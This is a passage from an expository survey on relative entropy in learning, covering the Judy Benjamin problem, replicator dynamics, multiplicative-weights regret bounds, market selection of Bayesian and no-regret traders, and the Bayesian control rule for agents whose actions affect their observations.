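| Share of patrols in Red territory | Fall with minimum relative entropy, bits | Fall if Blue stays at 1/2, bits |
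|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.091 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| 90% | 0.091 | 0.170 |

The information about Red territory doesn't help forecast which patrols are in Blue territory. The rule compensates by raising the probability of Blue until the forecast improves by the same amount whatever the true share of patrols in Blue territory. This is a sensible precaution for someone who doubts the original figure of 1/2, but someone who trusts that figure does slightly better by keeping it.

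### Replies to the objection

Williams pointed out that if the officer's figure were 1, the officer would in effect be telling Judy that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3, which is also the limit of the minimum relative entropy answers. A rule that kept Blue at 1/2 for every figure below 1 would have to jump to 2/3 when the figure reached 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for minimizing relative entropy. According to *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013), he later rejected the intuitive answer of 1/2 on these grounds, though his audiences overwhelmingly preferred it.

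Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as evidence about what headquarters believes. In their model, Judy assigns equal likelihood to every way headquarters could divide its probability among the four areas, and her own probabilities are averages of those headquarters might hold. She knows that headquarters will report its probability for the Headquarters area given Red territory, whatever the value. The reported figure is then independent of the probability headquarters gives to Blue, so conditioning on it leaves Judy's probability of Blue at 1/2. This holds even if the figure is 1, which they interpret as rounded rather than as proof that she isn't in the Second Company area.

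Grove and Halpern acknowledge that their result depends on their assumptions. "Equally likely" has no unique meaning for a continuous range of beliefs, and headquarters might have been able to send other kinds of message. A simpler case shows how much it can matter how a message was chosen. Suppose the officer knows where Judy is and tells her that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. If he was answering a question about that area, the probability that she is in Blue territory rises to 2/3. But suppose he always names one Red area where she isn't, choosing at random if she is in Blue territory. He would always name the Second Company area if she were in the Red Headquarters area, but only half the time if she were in Blue territory. The prior probabilities of those two locations are 1/4 and 1/2, so they are now equally likely, and the probability of Blue territory stays at 1/2.

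Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study this problem in general, with the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. Conditioning on the content of a message gives the right answer only if the message was equally likely in every situation consistent with it. A similar condition justifies Jeffrey's rule. For constraints that Jeffrey's rule can't handle, they find simple settings in which minimizing relative entropy almost never gives the same result as conditioning on how the message arose.

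They also cite a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that no model of the message makes conditioning agree with minimum relative entropy in Judy's case. The conflict is clear if she knows in advance that she will hear some figure. Her present probability of Blue must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards. Under the minimum relative entropy rule, that average is above 1/2 unless she is sure the figure will be 1/2, so she should have raised her probability before the radio came on.

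This is a strong objection to using the rule for every message about probabilities. It doesn't affect the Pythagorean identity, which assumes that the constraint is true of the environment but assumes nothing about why the learner received it. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the rule, arguing that an intuitive approach to Judy's problem supports the minimum relative entropy answer.

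Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem, and that a different measure of distance can justify using it this way. One way to get the intuitive answer is to minimise D(old‖new) instead of D(new‖old). The change within Red territory is then weighted by Judy's old probability of being there, which is fixed, so she has no reason to lower her new probability of being there. But the reversed rule no longer guarantees an improvement. In the example with many patrols, the divergence falls by 0.189 bits times the share of patrols in Red territory, so it doesn't fall at all if every patrol is in Blue territory.

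## Natural selection, markets and weighted experts

Bayes' rule is a special case of a rule that multiplies each share of a total by a measure of its success, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share = old share × success / average success

The same rule describes natural selection, the movement of wealth between traders, and a common way of weighting experts. Relative entropy tracks the changes in all three, but it doesn't always fall, and the distribution it is measured from need not generate data.

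| Setting | Share | Success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | Weight of a hypothesis | Probability the hypothesis gave to the observation | The learner's forecast |
| Population | Fraction belonging to one type | Fitness | Mean fitness |
| Weighted experts | Weight of an expert | A number that grows with the expert's payoff | Its weighted average |
| Market | A trader's share of the wealth | Fraction of wealth the trader bet on the outcome | Price of a bet on the outcome |

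### Bayes' rule as selection

Suppose a population of bacteria contains equal numbers of two types. In one generation, type A leaves 1.6 descendants per individual and type B leaves 1. Mean fitness is 1.3, so type A's share rises to 0.5 × 1.6/1.3, or 0.615. The earlier learner, which started with equal weights on 0.8 and 0.5, also raised its weight on 0.8 to 0.615 after seeing heads, because 0.8/0.5 equals 1.6/1. Biologists call the rule for updating the types' shares the discrete replicator dynamic. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2010) sets out the correspondence between this rule and Bayes' rule.

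Shalizi noticed the same analogy and found his convergence theorem through it. He describes Bayesian updating as selection without mutation in a fluctuating environment. This selection is especially simple because the success of a hypothesis depends on the observation but not on the weights of the other hypotheses. An animal's fitness, however, often depends on what other animals are doing, and this can completely change how relative entropy behaves.

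### The replicator equation

Many populations change continuously instead of in separate generations. Let Pᵢ be the number of individuals of type i, and suppose it grows at the rate fᵢPᵢ, where the fitness fᵢ can depend on the whole population. Let pᵢ be the type's share of the total. Differentiating pᵢ = Pᵢ / ΣPⱼ gives the replicator equation:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ ( fᵢ − mean fitness ), where mean fitness = Σ pⱼfⱼ

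A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean. Now take any fixed mix of types q. In D(q‖p), only the terms −qᵢ ln pᵢ change over time, so

rate of change of D(q‖p) = −Σ qᵢ ( fᵢ − mean fitness ) = Σ pᵢfᵢ − Σ qᵢfᵢ = f·(p − q)

Baez and Pollard derive this result and trace it to earlier work by Harper, Ethan Akin and others. Σ pᵢfᵢ is the mean fitness of the residents, and Σ qᵢfᵢ is the mean fitness a few newcomers would have among them if their mix of types were q. The divergence therefore falls whenever such newcomers would reproduce faster than the residents.

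A standard example is a contest between aggressive animals, called hawks, and peaceful ones, called doves. When two hawks fight, each loses 1 unit of fitness on average. A hawk gains 2 units against a dove, which gets nothing, and two doves get 1 unit each. If hawks make up a fraction h of the population, their fitness exceeds the doves' by 1 − 2h, so hawks do better when they make up less than half the population. For a q that is half hawks, the formula gives a rate of −2(h − ½)², which is never positive. If the population starts with 10% hawks, the divergence is 0.511 nats and initially falls at 0.32 nats per unit of time.

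### Information left to learn

D(q‖p) never rises, whatever the starting population, if newcomers with the mix q would do at least as well as the residents in every possible population:

q·f(p) ≥ p·f(p) for every p

Baez and Pollard call such a q dominant and describe D(q‖p) as the information the population has left to learn. This is the information gained in moving from the present mix to q, and selection never increases it. In *Information Geometry (Part 11)*, Baez (2012) prefers it to ordinary entropy because ordinary entropy can rise or fall even when every type has constant fitness. If the fitter of two types starts at 1% of the population, ordinary entropy rises until the types are equally common and then falls, while D(q‖p), with q a population made up entirely of the fitter type, falls throughout.

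The word "learn" applies only loosely to the hawk and dove example, because q there is a stable population, not a distribution that generates observations. "Half hawks" results from how the animals treat each other, so it isn't a fact about the environment that they could discover. The mathematics matches Bayesian learning most closely when one type is best in every circumstance. Then q puts all its weight on that type, and D(q‖p) is minus the log of the type's share, just as belief divergence is minus the log of the weight on the true hypothesis.

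Dominance is a demanding condition, and John Maynard Smith, who founded evolutionary game theory, used a weaker one. In an evolutionarily stable state, the residents do better than any small group of invaders with a different mix. Harper proves that a mix containing every type is evolutionarily stable exactly when the divergence from it falls in all nearby populations. Far from the stable state, the divergence can rise. Suppose each driver's success is the fraction of other drivers who use the same side of the road. "Everybody drives on the left" is evolutionarily stable, but if only 40% of drivers start on the left, the divergence from that state rises at 0.12 nats per unit of time, because the population is shifting toward driving on the right. Baez also warns that real populations reach evolutionarily stable states only approximately, over short times and in small regions.

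Separate generations add another difficulty, because the population can overshoot. Suppose members of the rarer of two types always leave ten times as many descendants each as members of the more common type. The even mix is evolutionarily stable, but a population with shares of 60% and 40% moves to 13% and 87% in one generation, and its divergence from the even mix rises from 0.03 bits to 0.57. Harper states that the divergence from a stable state also falls with separate generations. This example shows that the claim is false in general, and the proof uses an inequality about averages of logarithms in the wrong direction.

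### Rock-paper-scissors

*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out that when a type's fitness depends on how common other types are, selection can keep favouring fitter members of a population without improving any fixed objective, because the objective changes as the population changes.

In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so that

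fitness of rock = share of scissors − share of paper

and similarly for the other two. Let q be the uniform mix, with a third of each. Two facts determine what happens to the divergence from q:

- The mean fitness of the population is zero, because every win for one member is a loss for another.
- The three fitnesses add up to zero, because each share appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average fitness under q is therefore zero as well.

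In continuous time, f·(p − q) is then 0 − 0, so D(q‖p) stays constant. A population that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors is 0.082 bits from the uniform mix and never gets closer. It cycles, with each type becoming common in turn. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) shows that almost every population in a zero-sum evolutionary game keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point if the game has an equilibrium in which every type is present. Similar constants exist for separate players who adjust their strategies. With two players, the sum of their divergences from such an equilibrium stays constant, as *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) explains. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) finds a weighted sum that stays constant in a class of games with more players.

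With discrete steps, the divergence grows. Suppose each step multiplies every share by e^(ηf), where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and then rescales. The change in divergence is

new D(q‖p) − old D(q‖p) = ln Σ pᵢe^(ηfᵢ) − η Σ qᵢfᵢ

The last term is zero. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the first term is at least η Σ pᵢfᵢ, which is also zero. The two sides are equal only if all three fitnesses are the same, which happens only at the uniform mix. So from any other mix of all three types, every step takes the population further from the uniform mix. The population spirals outwards, and the rarest type comes ever closer to extinction. With η = 1, one step raises the divergence for the population above from 0.082 bits to 0.104.

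The rise in each step is roughly proportional to η². With steps a tenth as large, each adds about a hundredth as much, but a full cycle takes ten times as many steps, so the rise per cycle falls to about a tenth. The rise disappears in the continuous limit. The drift persists when the rule is randomised. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same divergence to show that players who follow such a rule also tend to end up neglecting some of their strategies.

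A small change to the rule, called the optimistic version, reverses the drift. It counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones, in effect using the latest payoffs to forecast the next. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who use this version in a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium that includes every strategy. Their divergence from the equilibrium goes to zero exponentially fast, but the rate depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, δ. The time needed can grow exponentially with 1/δ, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible for this rule. For any fixed number of rounds, there are games in which the players stay far from the equilibrium in relative entropy throughout. If each player has only two strategies, they still pass through mixes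 from which neither could gain much by switching.

### Weighted experts

The same identity gives a guarantee for a learner that knows nothing about where its payoffs come from. Suppose ten experts offer advice in each round, and each piece of advice earns a payoff between 0 and 1. The learner divides its stake among the experts in proportion to their weights, so its payoff is the weighted average of theirs. (If it instead follows one expert drawn at random with these weights, the results below apply to its expected payoff.) After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(ηg), where g is that expert's payoff, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

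For any fixed set of weights q, the divergence from q to the learner's weights p falls in one round by

old D(q‖p) − new D(q‖p) = η Σ qᵢgᵢ − ln Σ pᵢe^(ηgᵢ)

As a function of η, the last term starts at zero with a slope equal to the learner's payoff, Σ pᵢgᵢ. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1/4. The term is therefore at most η Σ pᵢgᵢ + η²/8, and

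fall in D(q‖p) ≥ η × ( payoff of q − learner's payoff ) − η²/8

So whenever q beats the learner by more than η/8 in a round, the learner's weights move towards q. The learner can't keep losing to q by that much, because the divergence would eventually have to go below zero. Adding up the inequality over n rounds gives

total payoff of q − learner's total payoff ≤ D(q‖starting weights)/η + ηn/8

Computer scientists call the shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight the learner's regret. Let q put all its weight on the best expert, and let the learner start with equal weights on N experts. The starting divergence is ln N. The bound is lowest when η = √(8 ln N / n), which gives

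regret ≤ √( (n/2) ln N )

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and the learner finishes at most about 34 behind the best expert, or 0.034 per round. With a thousand experts, the limit rises only to 59. The choice of η matters more. With ten experts, the limit is 127 when η = 1 and 232 when η = 0.01.

None of this requires a true distribution. The payoffs can come from a fixed process, a changing one, or an opponent who sees the weights and chooses the payoffs that hurt the learner most. The guarantee is correspondingly modest, because it compares the learner only with its best expert, which may be bad. It also doesn't imply that the weights converge. In rock-paper-scissors, the population drifts away from the uniform mix but never earns less than it, since both have an average payoff of zero.

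Bayes' rule under log loss has a much better guarantee. If an expert's payoff is the log of the probability it gave to the outcome, and η = 1, then Σ pᵢe^(gᵢ) is the probability that the mixture gave to the outcome. The fall in divergence then exactly equals the learner's extra log loss compared with q, without the η²/8, because the learner's payoff is now the log of an average instead of an average of logs. A learner with ten experts is therefore never more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, behind the best one, however long the record is and whatever produced it. Shalizi adds that nearly all his results about misspecified Bayesian learners would carry over to multiplicative weights with other losses, provided each expert's average loss converges.

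### Wealth moves by Bayes' rule

Markets can apply the rule without anyone in them doing so. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a market in which traders can buy one asset for each possible outcome. An asset pays one dollar if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Every trader saves the same fraction of his wealth and bets his beliefs, as Kelly's gambler does, but here the odds come from the traders themselves. The price of each asset is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If outcome x occurs, then

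new wealth share = old wealth share × trader's probability for x / price of x

This is Bayes' rule, with the traders as hypotheses and the price as the forecast. Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and the first thinks a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 while the second thinks the probability is 0.5. A bet that pays a dollar on heads costs 65 cents, and after one heads the first trader holds 61.5% of the wealth. If 0.8 is the true probability, the log of the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows by an average of 0.278 bits per flip, which is the difference between their relative entropies from the truth. After a hundred flips with 80 heads, the first trader has nearly all the wealth, so the price of heads is almost exactly 80 cents even though neither trader has changed his mind.

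If no trader's beliefs are correct, the wealth goes to the trader whose beliefs have the least relative entropy from the truth, and prices end up as wrong as those beliefs. Prices may have been more accurate at the start. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* observes that by selecting the most accurate trader, the market loses the gains from balancing opposite biases. A misspecified Bayesian learner suffers the same loss. When several traders are equally far from the truth, wealth keeps moving between them and prices never settle.

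Traders can also learn. Blume and Easley consider Bayesians who spread their beliefs smoothly over models that all include the truth but differ in their number of parameters. Each additional parameter lowers a trader's log wealth by about ½ ln n over n rounds, so a trader with one unnecessary parameter falls behind a trader without it by a factor of √n, apart from a constant factor. He eventually learns the truth but loses nearly all his wealth to the competitor who learned it sooner.

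### When accurate traders lose

The result depends on how much traders save. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − D(truth‖belief)

The discount factor β measures patience, and in the market above it equals the fraction of wealth a trader saves each round. The wealth share of any trader whose index is below the highest goes to zero. Suppose one trader has accurate beliefs and saves 90% of his wealth each round, while another believes the probability of heads is 0.65 instead of the true 0.8 but saves 96%. Their indices are −0.105 and −0.095, so the mistaken trader's share of wealth approaches 100% and the price of heads approaches 65 cents.

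Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that if markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every outcome, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. The 2008 survey adds that this result requires total wealth to stay within fixed limits. If wealth grows forever, traders' other preferences matter too, and a trader with worse beliefs can end up with all the wealth.

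Missing markets can also protect a mistaken trader. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, the only asset doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another believes that it triples. Both prefer to save more when they expect a higher return, so the informed trader saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. If they start with equal wealth, the informed trader has only 1.7% of the total after ten periods. The optimist would vanish if the informed trader could bet against him, but there is no market for that bet.

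High expected returns don't guarantee that a trader survives. At even odds on the 0.8 coin, a trader who believes 0.95 multiplies his wealth by 1.54 per round on average, compared with 1.36 for one who believes 0.8. But his wealth typically grows by only 0.076 bits per round, while the other trader's grows by 0.278. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that traders like this could survive as a group, because a lucky few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this argument depends on taking the number of traders to infinity before time. With any fixed number of traders, however large, the whole group's share of wealth eventually goes to zero.

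### Bayesian traders against no-regret traders

A trader doesn't need a list of hypotheses to invest well. No-regret methods adjust investments according to past returns and guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare traders who use such methods with Bayesians in a complete market. They measure regret in log wealth, against the best fixed division of money in hindsight. This benchmark is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one compares two traders:

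ln( A's wealth / B's wealth ) = B's regret − A's regret + a constant

The constant depends only on the traders' initial wealth. A trader therefore survives only if his regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's, which low regret per round doesn't guarantee.

Even someone who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the observed frequencies differ slightly from them. Over a long run of coin tosses, this regret averages about half a nat. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth does almost as well. It is as if he divided his money among the hypotheses in proportion to their prior weights and invested each share separately. If he gave the truth a prior weight of one tenth, he always has at least a tenth of the money he would have had by knowing it from the start, so he survives.

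Good no-regret methods have regret that grows like ln n, which is enough to drive their share of wealth to zero when they compete with a trader who knows the true probability. A Bayesian who forecasts by Laplace's rule has regret of the same order. On a fair coin, his total divergence corresponds to having about 1/15 of that trader's wealth after 1,000 tosses and about 1/480 after a million. His forecasts are nearly perfect by then, but his share still goes to zero. Among traders whose regret grows like ln n, the share of those with a larger constant multiplying ln n also goes to zero.

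The ranking reverses if the Bayesian's list omits the truth. His regret then grows in proportion to n, and he vanishes in competition with any no-regret trader, however small his error, but this can take a long time. If his best hypothesis is one percentage point off for a nearly fair coin, he can keep more than half the wealth for up to about 50,000 rounds against a competitor with regret ln n, and about 25 million rounds against one with regret √n, according to Easley and colleagues' formula. In one of their simulations, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian's closest hypothesis was 0.8. He held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but his no-regret competitor had nearly all of it in the second half of a million-round run.

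Easley and colleagues also study a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth but who makes small random errors when updating. In each round, he gives slightly too much weight either to the new observation or to his old beliefs, with equal probability. They prove that his beliefs never converge, even though the errors average out to zero, so his regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. The errors multiply the log odds from past evidence by 1 + η or 1 − η, and one of each multiplies them by 1 − η², which is below 1. Old evidence therefore fades, and recent chance events keep influencing his beliefs. The theorem doesn't give the size of the regret per round, which may be tiny if the errors are small. With errors of 1%, old evidence typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight, and by then much new evidence has replaced it.

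One of the two proposed remedies adds 1/t² to every weight after the update in round t and then rescales the weights. This resembles fixed share with a switching rate that falls over time. The additions sum to a finite amount, so regret stays bounded with high probability if the environment never changes. They also keep any hypothesis on the list from becoming too improbable to recover, and each change in the environment adds regret of order ln n.

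The other remedy is for a trader whose list may omit the truth. He invests as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret method would have done, and switches to that method permanently if he falls behind it by more than a threshold that grows slightly faster than √t. If the truth is on his list, the chance that he switches during a run of n rounds is at most 1/n, and his expected regret stays bounded. If it isn't, his regret is at most slightly more than order √n. That bound is too weak to guarantee that he survives against a competitor whose regret grows like ln n.

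## Learners whose actions affect what they observe

A learner that acts can go wrong in two ways that a learner that only observes can't. It can mistake its own choices for evidence about the environment, and it can avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs. In the second case, its forecasts can be perfect at every step even though its beliefs about the environment never become correct.

### One record of actions and observations

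In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2010) model an agent and its environment as together producing a single record of alternating actions and observations. Given the history, the agent determines the probability of each action and the environment determines the probability of each observation. The agent also predicts the probability of each observation, so one can describe it as a probability distribution over whole records.

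For each hypothesis m, Ortega and Braun assume that a designer already has a suitable agent Pₘ. If m is true, Pₘ forecasts the observations correctly and acts as the designer wants. The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true and needs one agent, A, for all of them. Ortega and Braun choose A to minimise the expected relative entropy from the agent designed for the actual environment:

Σ w(m) D(Pₘ‖A)

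For a passive observer, a record x consists only of observations. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on A, the sum is then

−Σₓ ( Σₘ w(m) Pₘ(x) ) log A(x)

This is the cross-entropy of A when records come from the Bayes mixture. It is lowest when A equals the mixture, so the best passive observer is the Bayesian predictor. As before, the prior limits this predictor's total divergence.

### Why a learner's own action is not evidence

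If the record includes actions, the same calculation gives an agent that draws its actions from the mixture and then updates its weights on both its actions and its observations. This agent can reach false beliefs because it treats its own actions as evidence about the environment.

Suppose one of two levers always pays and the other never does. Lever 1 pays under hypothesis 1, lever 2 pays under hypothesis 2, and each hypothesis has a weight of one half. The agent designed for each hypothesis pulls the lever that pays under it. The learner has no reason to prefer either lever, so it picks one at random, say lever 1. The agent for hypothesis 1 would have made this choice with probability 1, and the agent for hypothesis 2 with probability 0. Applying Bayes' rule to the choice therefore puts all the weight on hypothesis 1 before the learner has seen any outcome. If hypothesis 2 is true, the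 learner is now certain that lever 1 will pay when it won't, and its step divergence is infinite.

The update would be correct for someone watching an expert who knows which lever pays. The formula for the minimum takes an average over records that the specially designed agents would produce, and in those records the choice of lever is evidence about which one pays. The learner's own choice gives no such evidence, because the learner didn't know which lever pays when it chose.

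The solution is to treat the action as an intervention. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. The learner therefore gives its chosen action probability 1 under every hypothesis, so the weights stay at one half, as does the forecast probability that lever 1 will pay. Once the learner sees whether it pays, it knows which hypothesis is true. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through the same problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. They point out that the right calculation depends on the causal order. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the choice would determine where the prize was.

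The error also occurs when nothing is certain. In another of their examples, one of five levers pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A learner that imitates the expert and counts its own pulls as evidence multiplies its odds for a lever over any other by 6 each time it pulls that lever. A pull that doesn't pay should cut those odds to a third, but combined with the factor of 6 it doubles them. In one simulated run, such a learner pulled the same bad lever 19 times out of 20, although it paid only five times. By the end, the learner's odds for that lever over the best one were about 31 billion to 1. Based on the payments alone, they would have been nearly 20,000 to 1 against it. Two of the three learners of this kind settled on a wrong lever, while all three that treated their actions as interventions were mostly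 pulling the best one by the end.

Most methods for learning to control a system don't have this problem. Ortega and Braun explain that these methods fix a policy in advance, so the action taken after any given history carries no further information. The problem arises when a learner is unsure which policy to follow and works it out while acting.

It also arises for imitators, such as a language model that has learned to predict what people write and then produces its own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. To fix this, they let the learner act during training and have an expert reveal what he would have done at each point. Recordings of the expert aren't enough in general, because they don't show what would have happened after a different action. But the error is small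 if the observations reveal what the expert knew. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related mistake in driving. The expert brakes for a hazard, which turns on a dashboard light, and an imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun repeat the minimisation with past actions treated as interventions. The term for the next action is again a cross-entropy, so the best probabilities are again a mixture, but with weights that depend only on the observations:

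probability of action a = Σ w(m) Pₘ(a)

After each observation o, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the probability Pₘ(o given a) of o after action a under each hypothesis. All these probabilities can depend on earlier actions and observations. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. An agent can follow it by drawing a hypothesis at random according to the weights, taking the action suited to it, and updating on the result.

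William Thompson proposed the same kind of randomisation in 1933 for comparing two drugs. If the first drug has a 70% chance of being the better one, 70% of the next patients should get it. A run of bad luck then can't permanently deprive patients of the better drug. This method is now called Thompson sampling, and researchers have mostly treated it as a useful heuristic. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013), Ortega and Braun argue that it follows from applying probability theory to an agent's uncertainty about its policy.

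In their 2010 experiments, they used the Bayesian control rule to play a slot machine with ten levers for 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 1,000 machines. A simpler method usually pulled the lever that looked best and occasionally pulled a random one. Its rate of pulling the best lever levelled off at about 60%. The Bayesian control rule did about as well in the long run as Gittins indices, a method that maximises expected discounted reward in problems of this kind. Gittins indices did much better early on, but took several hours to compute.

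A learner that minimises relative entropy can earn much less reward than one that maximises expected reward. Suppose a machine has two buttons and gives a reward after ten presses of the right button in a row. The learner doesn't know which button is right, but could find out by pressing either one ten times in a row. The Bayesian control rule instead draws a new hypothesis before every press, so it presses the buttons at random and needs about 1,000 presses on average to press the same button ten times in a row. Ortega and Braun suggest keeping each hypothesis for several steps, but note that this can also fail if the environment changes.

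### When the rule finds the right policy

To find out whether the rule ends up acting like the agent designed for the true hypothesis μ, Ortega and Braun follow the log ratio between the probabilities that μ and a false hypothesis m gave to the observations:

dₜ = Σ log( Pμ(o given a) / Pₘ(o given a) )

The divergence process for a false hypothesis m is the running sum, over observations, of the log ratio between the probability the true hypothesis gave each observation and the probability m gave it. If this sum grows without limit, the learner's weight on m goes to zero. The expected increase at each step is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses' forecasts for the action taken. It is never negative, and it is zero when both hypotheses make the same forecast for that action. How fast a learner rejects a false hypothesis therefore depends on which actions it takes.

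Their convergence proof covers finitely many hypotheses and needs two conditions. The first is bounded variation. When the steps are grouped by the hypothesis the agent was acting on, the log ratio over any group must, with high probability, stay within a fixed distance of its expected value. The weight of the true hypothesis then stays above some positive level, so the agent keeps acting on it from time to time and eventually rejects every hypothesis that following the true policy would show to be false.

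The remaining hypotheses forecast the same observations as the truth as long as the agent follows the true policy. The second condition, consistency, is that they all recommend the same actions in the long run. Suppose two hypotheses agree about levers 1 and 2 and differ only about lever 3. If one recommends lever 1 and the other lever 2, the agent will never learn which is right, and it will keep switching between the two levers. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) compares the condition to the sure-thing principle in decision theory. If both policies aim at the same goal and neither uses lever 3, a disagreement about lever 3 shouldn't affect the choice between levers 1 and 2.

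Bounded variation requires the log ratio to stay within a fixed distance of its expected value. If a lever pays at random, the gap between the two typically grows with the square root of the number of pulls, so the condition excludes the slot machines in Ortega and Braun's own experiments. But the true hypothesis would keep its weight without this condition. The earlier result that the truth has at most a 10% chance of ever losing nine-tenths of its weight holds however a learner chooses its actions, provided the learner doesn't count them as evidence.

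*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) avoids the condition by studying a variant that keeps each drawn hypothesis for longer. With a countable set of hypotheses that includes the truth, the variant's expected future reward approaches, on average, the best possible from its current situation. That best may be low because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, some environments contain traps from which no agent can escape, and an agent may fall into one while exploring. Guaranteeing that the reward lost per step goes to zero therefore also requires assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

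### False beliefs with perfect forecasts

Suppose lever 1 pays a dollar with probability 0.5, and the learner knows this. Lever 2 pays a dollar with probability 0.9, but the learner thinks the probability could be either 0.9 or 0.3. If the learner gives weight w to 0.9, it expects lever 2 to pay 0.3 + 0.6w dollars, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from lever 1 when w is below one third.

If w is 0.3, lever 2 looks slightly worse, at 48 cents a pull, so a learner that always takes the better-looking lever pulls lever 1. The learner finds out nothing about lever 2 from the result, so w stays at 0.3 and it pulls lever 1 again. It forecasts every result with the right probability, so its step divergence is always zero. But its belief divergence stays at 1.74 bits forever, and it loses an average of 40 cents a pull.

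The limit on total divergence still holds for the actions the learner takes, but it no longer guarantees good decisions. The earlier bound on extra loss applied to a learner that saw the same observations whatever it did. Here, the decision depends on the forecast for lever 2, which the learner never tests.

Even with a higher starting weight, the learner can permanently abandon lever 2. With w at one half, it pulls lever 2 first, but if that pull doesn't pay, w drops to 0.125 and the learner never tries that lever again. It abandons lever 2 at some point in about a fifth of runs.

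This learner errs by considering only the next pull. With w at 0.3 and two pulls left, trying lever 2 first and then choosing the better-looking lever earns $1.046 on average by the learner's own beliefs, compared with $1 for pulling lever 1 twice. But even a learner that plans perfectly may rationally keep a false belief if testing it is expensive or if the learner gives little weight to future earnings.

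The Bayesian control rule pulls lever 2 whenever it draws the 0.9 hypothesis, which at first happens 30% of the time. If lever 2 really pays with probability 0.9, evidence from these pulls accumulates and the learner moves to lever 2. If the probability is really 0.3, the consistency condition fails, because the right policy is to pull lever 1, which gives no evidence against the 0.9 hypothesis. The rule still succeeds, because it pulls lever 2 whenever it draws the false hypothesis, and those pulls provide the evidence against it. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the rule to succeed.

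Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a learner that never explores gets stuck on a worse lever. Their learner starts with some sample results, picks the hypothesis that best fits its data by least squares, and pulls the lever that is best under that hypothesis. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if it makes a worse lever look best and is right about what that lever pays. The hypothesis that lever 2 pays with probability 0.3 is a decoy, because it makes lever 1 look best and is right about lever 1. They prove that, with finitely many hypotheses that include the truth, if there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample from each lever, it has a positive chance of pulling the wrong lever for ever, though that chance may be very small. Without a decoy, its average loss per pull goes to zero.

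Knowing how the levers are related can remove the decoy. If the learner knew that the two probabilities add up to 1.4, it could infer from seeing lever 1 pay half the time that lever 2 pays 90% of the time. However, decoys are the norm in most of the standard problems that Slivkins and colleagues examine. This matters for online shops, which can't make customers test unfamiliar products. If customers buy whatever has the best reviews, a better product may never get the purchases that would show its quality.

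### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Berk's theorem, that a misspecified learner ends up with the hypotheses closest to the truth, assumes that the learner doesn't influence its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend it to learners that do. If a learner takes action x with probability σ(x), they measure how far a hypothesis θ is from the truth by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D( truth given x ‖ θ given x )

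This is the average relative entropy between the true and the predicted results of each action, weighted by how often the learner takes it. Actions it never takes don't count. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour σ together with a belief that meets two conditions:

- Every action the learner takes is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ).

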